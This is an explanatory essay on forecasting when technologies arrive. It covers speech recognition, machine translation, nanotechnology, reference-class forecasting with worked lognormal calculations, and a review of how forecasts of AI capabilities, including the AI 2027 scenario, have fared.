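The revival of video calling was much harder to predict, because it depended on equipment that people would buy for other reasons. An article in Invention & Technology missed it even after 2000, calling the Picturephone the technology of the future that "always will be" and treating internet video calls as a niche product at best.

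### Speech recognition and the arithmetic of reliability

In 1952 engineers at Bell Labs built Audrey, a machine that recognised spoken digits. IBM's Shoebox recognised 16 words in 1962, and Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy recognised 1,011 in 1976. Dragon Dictate went on sale in 1990, but its users had to pause after every word. With IBM's MedSpeak, in 1996, they no longer had to. Apple put its assistant Siri on the iPhone in 2011, 59 years after Audrey.

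Part of that delay comes from counting Audrey as a prototype. Audrey could tell ten words apart, a much smaller task than taking dictation, just as Reis's telephone demonstrated melodies rather than conversation. But after researchers moved on to large vocabularies, the systems still made too many mistakes, and a low error rate does more damage than it seems to.

Suppose a job has 20 steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds with probability *p*. If failures are independent, the whole job succeeds with probability *p*²⁰, which is 36% when *p* is 95% and 82% when *p* is 99%.

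Now suppose engineers start with a system that gets each step right 80% of the time, and that they halve the error rate every five years:

| Years after the prototype | Success per step | Success over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1% |
| 5 | 90% | 12% |
| 10 | 95% | 36% |
| 15 | 97.5% | 60% |
| 20 | 98.75% | 78% |
| 25 | 99.4% | 88% |
| 30 | 99.7% | 94% |

Although the engineers never slow down, users who need the whole job to work nine times out of ten have to wait about 26 years. The prototype succeeds at single steps four times out of five, so someone watching it do them might well expect a product within a few years. But it is hopeless at the whole job for a decade, then becomes useful quite quickly.

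In real tasks, errors tend to cluster in the hard cases, so a perfect run is more likely than the formula implies. Users can also catch and fix mistakes, although a passenger in a driverless car may not have time. When users can fix mistakes, the time it takes them becomes the main concern.

Suppose someone types 40 words a minute, speaks 120, and needs 15 seconds to find and correct each wrong word. Typing 100 words takes 150 seconds. Dictating them takes 50 seconds plus corrections, for a total of 200 seconds at 90% accuracy, 125 at 95%, and 65 at 99%. Raising the software's accuracy by nine percentage points therefore takes dictation from slower than typing to more than twice as fast. These speeds are made up, but almost any realistic ones would produce a similar threshold.

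Error rates are measurable, so a forecaster could have extended their trend. It is harder to predict how low an error rate users will demand, and whether accuracy is all that holds them back. Kurzweil's forecast that people would dictate most of their text by 2009 failed even though the software had become very accurate. Many people still avoided dictation because they don't like talking to a computer, especially with colleagues nearby.

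### Machine translation

On 7 January 1954, an IBM 701 computer in New York translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. Leon Dostert, the Georgetown University linguist who led the project with IBM, predicted in the company's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), that in "five, perhaps three years" electronic translation "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact".

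Dostert's forecast was far too early, but it was more careful than the common retelling, in which he promised to solve translation within five years. He said it wasn't yet possible to put in a Russian book and get out an English one, and he expected to begin with a separate dictionary for each technical field.

The system had a vocabulary of 250 items and six rules that matched code numbers attached to the words. For example, the Russian for "major general" puts the two words in the opposite order. The dictionary gave one word the code 21 and the other 110. Whenever the computer reached a 110, it looked back for a 21 and swapped the two words if it found one. Under other rules, it chose between two possible English translations by checking the code of a neighbouring word or ending.

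*The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) shows how little the translation program could do beyond the sentences chosen for the demonstration. It used only adjacent items to apply its rules and allowed at most two English translations for each item. None of the Russian sentences was a question, contained a negative or had more than one clause. The chemistry sentences followed a few patterns, so the program could have translated more like them with a bigger dictionary. The team had written dictionary entries specifically for the more varied sentences that impressed the journalists. Hutchins considers the program a showcase meant to attract funding rather than a prototype. It did eventually attract funding, but when the Georgetown researchers received their grant in 1956, they examined the 1954 method for a few months and abandoned it.

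Ten years of work on ordinary scientific text produced worse English than the demonstration had. National Academies' *The Present State of Machine Translation*, part of a 1966 report by a committee that the research funders had set up, prints samples from four systems. One turned the guinea pigs in an article on space biology into "maritime piglets". Another gave the reader a choice of meanings, such as "onion/bow". The committee also cites a 1965 study that tested how well people could read machine translations of Russian documents, compared with human ones:

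| Text | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, straight from the machine | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, corrected by an editor | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, straight from the machine | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, corrected by an editor | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Those losses might have been acceptable if the machine had been cheap, but it was expensive to run. The US Air Force's translation centre employed 43 people, including the editors, to produce 100,000 words a day. The National Academies committee found that a government service using human translators could translate the same amount faster and for less than half the price. As with dictation, the machine made so many mistakes that correcting them cancelled out the savings.

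People had good reason to doubt the 1954 demonstration of machine translation at the time. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1953), one of the first researchers in the field, had already written that fully automatic, highly accurate translation seemed "out of the question in the near future". Other research groups dismissed the demonstration when they read about it. Anyone could have asked who had chosen the sentences, and whether the machine could translate one that its makers had never seen.

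The sceptics were then too pessimistic. In 1960 Bar-Hillel published *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, and two years later Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that machine translation would "never approach" the quality of qualified human translators, even for scientific material. From 1977, a Canadian system called METEO translated about 30 million words of weather forecasts a year from English into French. METEO covered one functional area and one pair of languages, and it came about 18 years after Dostert's later date. In 2016 Google moved its translation service to neural networks, and machines now translate routine technical prose well enough that "never" looks plainly wrong. Bar-Hillel had also mentioned the view that the field was stuck unless it radically changed its approach, which would have been a better forecast. The field later moved from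 hand-written rules to methods that learn from large collections of translated text.

Victor Yngve, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came closest to being right. He told the committee he was convinced that automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical, but that it required basic knowledge nobody had yet, and that it was "anybody's guess" how soon they would get it. He also identified the obstacle, which was that a machine would have to understand what it was translating, and no one knew how to build one that did. When a technology needs a new scientific idea rather than a cheaper component, forecasters have no price or error rate to extrapolate, so they should give a very wide range of dates.

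### Molecular nanotechnology

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described molecule-sized machines that would put atoms in place to build almost anything, including copies of themselves. Many people feared that runaway copies would consume the living world. Some expected the technology soon, including Yudkowsky, who at about twenty predicted it by 2010. By 2026 nobody had publicly demonstrated such a machine.

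Drexler's best evidence came from biology. Living cells contain molecular machines that assemble proteins piece by piece, so building things this way is physically possible. But a cell makes a limited range of materials, in water, with machinery that evolved for the purpose. In the most famous laboratory result of the period, researchers at IBM in 1989 used the tip of a microscope to arrange 35 xenon atoms, one at a time, into the company's initials on a very cold metal surface. This was even further from what Drexler had in mind, because the researchers hadn't built a machine, let alone one that could build other machines.

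The chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that the machines couldn't work as described. Their arms, being made of atoms, would be too bulky to fit into the space where a reaction happens, and the atoms they carried would stick to them. Drexler replied that enzymes work without such arms and that his designs didn't need them either. The two experts disagreed about the basic mechanism, which rarely happens with something that already works, but their dispute doesn't show that the technology is impossible.

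None of the six causes explains why molecular nanotechnology is late, because the technology has never had a prototype to delay. A forecaster in 1990 could have learned that no prototype existed by asking for a demonstration. Products typically take about ten years to go from prototype to first sale, but the forecaster couldn't have used that figure to choose a date without a prototype to count from. Even machine translation, which had been run on a computer by 1954, took decades.

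The word "nanotechnology" can also confuse anyone grading these forecasts today, because companies use it to sell sunscreens and coatings that contain very small particles. Those products have almost nothing in common with the machines Drexler described.

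## Turning past lags into a dated forecast

To forecast when a prototype will reach its users, it works better to start with how long other inventions took and then adjust for the remaining obstacles. Guessing how long each obstacle will take to overcome and adding up the guesses usually gives too short a total, for reasons psychologists have studied since the 1970s.

### The planning fallacy

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) distinguishes two kinds of evidence. *Singular* information concerns the case at hand, such as the plot and style of a new novel. *Distributional* information concerns the outcomes of similar cases, such as how many copies novels usually sell. People rely mostly on singular information, even when it is scanty and unreliable. When they plan a project, they think through its steps and underestimate how long it will take, an error Kahneman and Tversky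 call the *planning fallacy*. Wishful thinking can't fully explain it, because people often underestimate even when it is against their interest.

Part of their explanation is that small risks add up, which is why a 20-step job will probably fail even when each step is 95% reliable. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather is good. Planners ignore each problem because it is unlikely, but the chance that at least one will occur may be large. Planners who add some slack rarely add enough, because they stay too close to their first guess.

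Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 56. Even when they assumed everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted only 49. The 56-day average excludes four students who still hadn't finished when the researchers stopped checking two semesters later.

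The fallacy applies to people's own plans. In another of these experiments, observers tended to overestimate how long someone else would take to finish a task. An inventor's announced date is therefore probably too early, but this research gives no reason to add years to an outsider's forecast.

### Reference-class forecasting

Kahneman and Tversky's remedy is to ask how long similar projects usually take. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) retells Kahneman's example of a team writing a new curriculum for Israeli high schools. The members' estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. One of them asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. He said that about 40% had given up and the others had taken seven to ten years. This team finished eight years later. The expert had already known about the other teams when he made his own estimate, but he hadn't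 taken them into account.

The anecdote is a good illustration but weak evidence, since the figures came from one man's memory. *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* quotes another version in which the chance of failure is 50% instead of 40%.

In *reference-class forecasting*, as Flyvbjerg describes it, the forecaster chooses a class of similar past projects, finds out how their outcomes were distributed, and places the new project within that distribution. The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004. Rail projects in Flyvbjerg's data had cost an average of 45% more than forecast. He thinks planners partly fooled themselves and partly lied to win funding, and that the method avoids both problems because it relies on the outcomes of earlier projects instead of anyone's promises. Companies that need investors have a similar motive to announce an early date for an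 invention.

The method corrects a bias, but it may not make individual forecasts more precise. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a short computer assignment and asked when they would finish it. Students who only recalled how earlier assignments had gone still predicted a date about one day too early. A second group also had to work out when they would finish if this assignment went like the earlier ones, and their predictions were almost unbiased. But those predictions still missed by 1.9 days on average, compared with 1.8 for students who got no help, and some were too late instead of too early. A forecast from a reference class therefore needs a range of dates.

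### The procedure

For an invention that already has a prototype, the method becomes:

1. Name the stage, the threshold and the place.
2. Choose a reference class of technologies whose lags run between the same two stages. Use a written rule to choose them, because the similar projects that people recall most easily are typically successes, as *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) points out.
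3. Fit a spread of lags to the class. People are bad at guessing a range. In studies that Kahneman and Tversky cite, people gave ranges they were 98% sure of, but the true value typically fell outside more than 25% of the time.
4. Account for the years that have already passed.
5. Allow for technologies that never arrive.
6. Adjust for known obstacles.
7. Write down what would change the forecast, and by how much.

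### A worked example

Suppose a company first demonstrated a device at the end of 2019, and at the end of 2026 nobody is producing it on a large scale, which we define as one factory anywhere in the world making 100,000 units a year. We want to estimate the chance that large-scale production will start by the end of 2031.

For the reference class we can use Ortt's high-tech products, which took 16 years on average to get from prototype to large-scale production. We also need to know how the lags are distributed around that average. Lags can't be negative but can be very long. A lognormal curve has this shape, and it means that the logarithms of the lags follow the ordinary bell curve.

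To fit a lognormal distribution, a forecaster takes the natural logarithm of every lag in the class, then calculates the average and standard deviation of the logarithms. For example, lags of 5, 8, 12, 20 and 35 years give a fitted median of about 13 years and a log standard deviation of about 0.76. Technologies that haven't yet reached the mass market belong in the class too, but their lags are known only to be at least as long as the time elapsed so far, so including them requires slightly more complicated statistics.

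For the device, we assume a median lag of 12.5 years and a log standard deviation of 0.7. About two-thirds of lags then fall between half and twice the median, or roughly 6 to 25 years. The average is 12.5 × e^(0.7²/2), or about 16 years, which matches Ortt's average. Ortt and Egyedi's average lag to first sale is also 12.5 years, but that is a different quantity from our median.

Let *F*(*t*) be the share of lags that are no longer than *t* years. To find it, we divide *t* by the median, take the logarithm, divide by 0.7, and look up the result in a table of the bell curve:

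| Years since prototype (*t*) | *t* ÷ 12.5 | Natural logarithm | Divided by 0.7 | *F*(*t*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.56 | −0.580 | −0.828 | 20.4% |
| 12 | 0.96 | −0.041 | −0.058 | 47.7% |

The device has already gone seven years without reaching large-scale production, so it can't be one of the fastest 20.4%. We want the share of the remaining cases that arrive between year 7 and year 12:

P = [*F*(12) − *F*(7)] / [1 − *F*(7)] = (0.477 − 0.204) / (1 − 0.204) = 0.273 / 0.796 = 34%

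The lognormal curve fits very fast inventions poorly. Under the curve, the chance of a lag as short as dynamite's one year is one in several thousand, yet dynamite is among the fifty products that Ortt and Egyedi studied. The poor fit doesn't affect the 34%, because the formula excludes lags shorter than seven years.

So far we have assumed that the device will reach large-scale production eventually. Now suppose that 30% of such prototypes never do. Out of 100 prototypes, 30 never arrive, and about 14 of the other 70 arrive within seven years. That leaves 86 still waiting, of which about 19 arrive in the next five years:

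P = 0.7 × 0.273 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.204) = 0.191 / 0.857 = 22%

The chance that the device will never arrive has risen from 30% to 35%, because the 30 failures are now a larger share of those that have not yet arrived.

| Large-scale production by the end of | If it is sure to arrive eventually | If 30% never arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 34% | 22% |
| 2036 | 59% | 38% |
| 2046 | 83% | 54% |

The date by which the device has an even chance moves from 2034 to 2043.

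The 30% share of prototypes that never arrive is also an assumption, and it affects the forecast more than the log standard deviation of 0.7 does. The 22% chance of arrival by 2031 would change by only about two percentage points if the standard deviation were 0.5 or 1.0 and the average stayed at 16 years. That chance would rise to 30% if only 10% of prototypes never arrived, and fall to 15% if half never did.

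There isn't a good count of the prototypes that fail, because most studies of lags left them out. The International Energy Agency (IEA) tracks both successful and unsuccessful energy technologies. The IEA's *Energy innovation has a commercialisation problem* (2026) reports that about 115 of the 640 technologies it tracks are on sale but not yet in real use, and that almost 80 of those had been on sale for more than five years. Of the technologies already on sale in 2020, only 20% have progressed further. Stalling is common in this field, but we can't tell which technologies have failed and which are only slow. If 20% of those still waiting moved on every five years, about half would still be waiting after 15 years. For an energy device that is already on sale, that 20% would be a better starting point than Ortt's average, because it measures progress from that stage.

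### Adjusting for obstacles

In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman describes the result from the reference class as the prediction to make when you know nothing about a case except its category, and as the anchor for later adjustments. Obstacles such as a high price or a missing component are reasons to adjust that prediction, but it is difficult to decide by how much.

Kahneman and Tversky move a forecast from the average of similar cases toward the forecaster's guess, by an amount that depends on how well people can predict this kind of outcome. They imagine a publisher who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when similar books average 4,000. If the publisher can pick the better seller of two manuscripts correctly 80% of the time, the estimate should move 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6, of the way from the average to the guess. That gives 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies. A publisher who picked correctly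 only half the time would do no better than chance and should stay at 4,000.

Suppose an engineer has studied the device's obstacles and expects large-scale production in three more years. In the reference class, half of the devices that have waited seven years and eventually arrive do so within another eight. If engineers like this one can tell which of two devices will arrive sooner 70% of the time, the engineer's estimate gets a weight of 0.4, and the combined estimate is 8 + 0.4 × (3 − 8), or six more years. We use the median wait instead of the average because a few very long lags pull the average up. To make the median remaining wait six years, we shorten the median total lag from 12.5 to about 9.8 years. Repeating the calculation with this new lag, and still assuming that 30% of devices never arrive, raises the chance of arrival by 2031 from 22% to 27%.

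A confident expert will probably find that adjustment too small. Kahneman and Tversky admitted in 1977 that nobody had systematically tested their procedure, so it is better to treat the weight as a check on enthusiasm than as a precise correction. Some obstacles also override the weighting. If the law requires a safety trial that takes six years, the device almost certainly won't be in large-scale production by 2031, regardless of how long other inventions took.

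### What would change the forecast

A forecaster should decide in advance how much a piece of news would change the forecast. Suppose that 60% of devices that go into large-scale production within five years have a factory under construction by this point, compared with 10% of the others. News of a factory under construction would then multiply the odds by six. A 22% chance, or odds of about 0.28 to 1, would rise to about 1.7 to 1, or 63%. These percentages are made up, but writing them down stops the forecaster from giving every press release too much weight.

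The forecast also changes the longer the device takes to arrive. If it still isn't in large-scale production at the end of 2031, the same formula gives it a 20% chance of arriving in the following five years, almost the same as before, but the chance that it never arrives rises from 35% to 45%. A device that still hadn't arrived after 20 years would have only a 13% chance of arriving in the next five and a 63% chance of never arriving.

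### Common errors, in numbers

The most serious mistake is to use a lag that ends at the wrong stage. Suppose a forecaster uses the lag to widespread use, with a median of 37 years and a log standard deviation of 0.4. For the same device, *F*(7) is practically zero and *F*(12) is about 0.2%, so the formula gives a chance of about 0.2% by 2031. Our 34%, which also assumed that the device would eventually arrive, is well over a hundred times as high. Both can be right, because the 34% is the chance that factories will have started large-scale production by then, while the 0.2% is the chance that most potential users will have the device. The 0.2% is wrong only if someone presents it as the chance of large-scale production.

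Forecasters can also mishandle the seven years that have passed:

| Method | Result | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the device as new and use *F*(5) | 10% by 2031 | ignores seven years of progress |
| Use *F*(12) | 48% by 2031 | includes the chance of arriving before 2027, which didn't happen |
| Subtract 7 from the average of 16 | 9 more years on average | the average still includes the fast cases |

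Without the fast cases, the average lag is about 19 years, so the device needs about 12 more years on average. Subtracting the years already waited from the average for all cases works even worse for a device that has waited 20 years, because it puts the arrival four years in the past.

Adding up the most likely length of each stage makes the total too short, even if every stage estimate is right. Suppose a device has three stages left, each with a 60% chance of taking four years and a 40% chance of taking twelve. Adding the most likely lengths gives 12 years, but if the delays are independent, the chance that all three stages take four years is only about 22% (0.6³). The most likely total is 20 years, with one slow stage, and the average is 21.6 years.

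If the same missing component would delay all three stages, they are either all fast or all slow. The 12-year total is then right 60% of the time, but the average is still 21.6 years because the other 40% of cases take 36 years.

A computer can avoid the addition error by drawing a random length for each stage and repeating this thousands of times. But according to *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017), such simulations still tend to underestimate, because their inputs come from people thinking about the details of one project. The simulation won't include a twelve-year stage if those people never imagined one.

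### When no class fits

The main objection to this method is that a really new technology may not belong to any class of past cases. Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of an effective cure for leukaemia as an example of a question with hardly any similar cases, and said that novel products can differ too much from one another for their times to market to be comparable. Flyvbjerg also concedes that unfamiliar technologies make it harder to choose a class, and that the method can miss unprecedented outcomes.

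Forecasters often have the opposite problem of too many possible classes. Hájek points out in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the probability of an event can change with how we classify it. For example, we could count the mobile phone as a replacement for the landline or as the start of a new market, and those two groups had different typical lags. Hájek argues that people who treat probabilities as personal degrees of belief face a version of the same problem, so relying on expert judgement doesn't avoid it. Kahneman and Tversky gave no rule for building a class beyond using similar cases, as *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) notes.

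Forecasters can sometimes find a reference class by changing the measure they use to compare cases. Kahneman and Tversky suggest comparing projects by the percentage they went over budget instead of by what they cost. For an invention, a forecaster could compare how long companies in many industries said their new products would take with how long they actually took. If the products typically took twice as long as announced, the forecaster would predict eight years for an invention promised in four.

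Another reply is to use several classes and weight them. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) did this for artificial general intelligence, defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. Davidson considered the most relevant class to be ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. Famous mathematical conjectures had the best data, which gave each about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year, but he considered them the least relevant.

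He put the chance of success in the first year of research at about 1 in 300. He then gave starting weights to several models, including 10–20% to the possibility that nobody would ever succeed, and shifted the weights toward the models under which the decades of failure since 1956 were most likely. His central estimate was an 8% chance by 2036. That estimate is now mainly of historical interest because he deliberately left out what AI systems could already do, but the method works for any technology.

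Suppose we aren't sure whether our device belongs with Ortt's products or with a slower class that has a median of 25 years and the same log standard deviation. We could start with weights of 40% and 30%, and keep 30% for never. To update each weight, we multiply it by the chance that a member of that group would still be waiting after seven years, then rescale the results so that they add up to 100%:

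| Group | Starting weight | Still waiting after 7 years | Weight now | Chance by 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median lag of 12.5 years | 40% | 80% | 35% | 34% |
| Median lag of 25 years | 30% | 97% | 32% | 12% |
| Never arrives | 30% | 100% | 33% | 0% |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the results gives 16%.

The starting weights are still a matter of opinion. Daniel Kokotajlo, in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, criticises forecasters who average several methods with weights chosen by intuition, and says the research on good forecasting doesn't recommend this. He also thinks people use the good reputation of reference classes to justify much looser comparisons. A reference class needs a larger sample and a closer resemblance than an analogy does, so one or two inventions that remind a forecaster of the device don't qualify.

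With enough data, forecasters can rely less on opinion. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) describes a way to forecast a company's sales by searching thirty years of records for similar firms. It measures similarity in three ways and pools the resulting groups. For the manufacturer 3M, the experts' forecast roughly matched the pooled group. For Amazon, the experts were more optimistic than the pooled group, which is a reason to ask them why. Nobody can do this for inventions yet, because Ortt had only 53 products, and only two or three of them might closely resemble a new device.

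Weighting is therefore a reasonable answer to the objection, as long as the forecaster also publishes the separate results. A reader who sees only the 16% can't tell that, if the device were sure to arrive, the figure would be 34% or 12% depending on its class.

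## How forecasts of AI capabilities have turned out

Forecasts of AI capabilities predict when a prototype will exist, which is when the lag to mass market begins. People have made these forecasts since the 1950s, and many now include dates and probabilities, so they are some of the easiest technology forecasts to score. The founders of the field expected general intelligence much too soon. In the 2020s, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI test scores would rise, although a few enthusiasts still predicted advances too early.

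### Chess and the first forecasts

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so Simon's timing error was +30 years. In 1990 Ray Kurzweil forecast that a computer would beat the champion by 2000. His error was −3 years if 2000 was his best guess, but he was right if he meant it as a deadline. Both men were forecasting about ten years ahead, so even an error of −3 years is just within the 30% rule. Kurzweil could extrapolate from decades of improvement in chess programs, while Simon had only a few weak programs to go on.

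In a study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder, Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original texts of early AI forecasts. He reports that many early researchers thought a machine able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought. They were wrong. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, could only play chess, so even a forecast of its victory that was correct to the month would have been little help in predicting when general intelligence would arrive.

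Muehlhauser found that optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 1972 and 1989. By 1970 he expected a machine more intelligent than any human in about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 15 years later than his earlier central date of 1979.

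Some of the most quoted forecasts were less rash than people now assume. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in rough manual work and in some kinds of problem solving. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI researcher Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contains so many errors that his denial is believable.

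A 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists is better evidence of what the field expected. In it, 27% expected computers to reach adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. No system had reached that level in every area by 2022, so the largest and most cautious group was right. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as something they might see soon. Muehlhauser also warns that the best-known collection of forecasts is a poor sample of expert opinion, because about 70% of its individual forecasts come from three small groups.

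### Mathematics since 2022

The errors changed direction once language models began to improve quickly. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, collected forecasts from 169 people. Some were experts in the subjects concerned, and others were *superforecasters*, who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. Several questions concerned *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of test problems used to compare AI systems. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that the two groups gave to what then happened:

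| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same improvement in language models produced all four results, so it is fairer to say that the forecasters badly misjudged that one improvement than to count four separate errors. The superforecasters were more wrong than the experts. If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would have implied a one-in-32,000 chance of all four happening, compared with about one in 500 for the experts' forecasts.

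Both groups in the tournament underestimated progress in computing but overestimated progress in climate technology, so general caution doesn't explain the error. The superforecasters' median forecast for how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 32 times the actual amount, and the experts' was 60 times.

Across all 38 settled questions, individual forecasters did not beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. The institute says this was partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly, so the result doesn't prove that extrapolation works best for AI.

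Forecasters may have done even worse on unsolved mathematics. The Millennium Prize problems are famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would solve a problem of that kind in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved one of the Millennium problems, Navier–Stokes, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Checking the proof could take years. If it holds, the researchers' 30-year forecast was about 28 years too long.

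Others expected AI to solve a Millennium problem sooner. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a paper about a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month, reports that experts gave a 60% chance of AI solving or helping to solve one by 2040. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's models would do this in 2025, a prediction that *2025 in AI predictions* marks as false. Todd gave only a 7% chance of it happening by the end of 2027.

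McLau's forecast gets a Brier score of 0.36, and Todd's would get 0.86 if the proof holds. But McLau missed by less than a year, while a grader who checked only whether AI had solved the problem by 2054 would give the researchers of 2024 a perfect score.

### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Forecasts of a single year's progress have been more accurate. Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked the public to forecast the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts of the 421 participants with the results. The last column below divides the actual gain by the forecast gain, so 1 means the forecast was exact.

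| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result | Actual ÷ forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

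This is a good result, but the participants were unusual in that half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. They forecast the benchmarks about equally well whether they expected this sooner or later. People can therefore agree on next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive, because they interpret the scores differently.

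The 88% forecast for SWE-bench Verified was probably higher than any single model could score. Epoch AI had run many models on the benchmark, and together those models had solved only 87% of the problems.

In late 2025, typical experts greatly underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hard programming problems. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast that the best score on the hard section of the benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

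GPT-5.2 achieved this on an earlier set of only 15 problems, of which it solved five, as a reader of the institute's article points out. The previous best models had solved one each, but three different problems between them. Five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate of anything from about 15% to 58%. The experts' 14% was almost certainly too low, but the result is too imprecise to tell by how much. Todd gives a higher score of 53% for the end of 2025, without explaining the difference.

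The experts also underestimated how quickly METR's *time horizon* would grow. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how long tasks take a skilled human and finds the task length at which a model succeeds a given share of the time. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026 the median expert expected the longest horizon at 80% success to be 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, before the survey closed.

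Todd made his own forecasts on the same panel and underestimated the pace of progress. He expected the best FrontierMath score to be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. He explains that progress had sped up in 2024 and he had assumed it would partly slow down again.

He had also thought of scores as rising in a straight line. Suppose a model's score goes from 2% to 4% in six months. Adding two points every six months gives 10% two years after the start. But benchmark scores tend to follow an S-curve, on which the odds of solving a problem grow by a constant factor. If the odds keep doubling every six months, the score after two years is about 25%, and a year later it is nearly 57%. A forecaster who adds points will therefore predict too low a score when a benchmark is about to be solved.

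### The AI 2027 scenario

The most closely watched forecast of the period is *AI 2027*, a story published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others. It describes month by month how AI might automate AI research and then far surpass human ability. Kokotajlo had forecast the years up to 2026 in a 2021 blog post, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that he got nearly everything right. Astral Codex Ten's author helped write *AI 2027*, so he isn't an independent judge, but he does list some errors in both directions. Kokotajlo expected an AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, and one did so in 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen.

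*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), written by the team behind the AI 2027 scenario, estimates how fast each quantity moved compared with the scenario. If the scenario has a score rising by ten points in a year and it rises by five, the pace is about 50%. The team estimated the combined pace at about 65% in February 2026 and raised the estimate to about 75% in July. Progress on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, was among the slowest by this measure. The scenario had the score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.

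The 65% figure is an average by category. Counting every prediction equally gives a higher mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which grew roughly as predicted. The team preferred to average by category because they were much less certain about what a given amount of computing power would achieve than about how much there would be. That is the right choice for judging a capability forecast.

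In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland describes a trade-off between plausibility and detail, since a detailed story is valuable even if that particular version is unlikely. Progress slower than the scenario's therefore doesn't mean the team was overconfident. The scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing, but Lifland expected later dates. In February 2026, Kokotajlo expected full automation of coding in 2029, and Lifland expected it in the early 2030s.

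By November they had changed their minds. METR had spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, with access to unreleased systems. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

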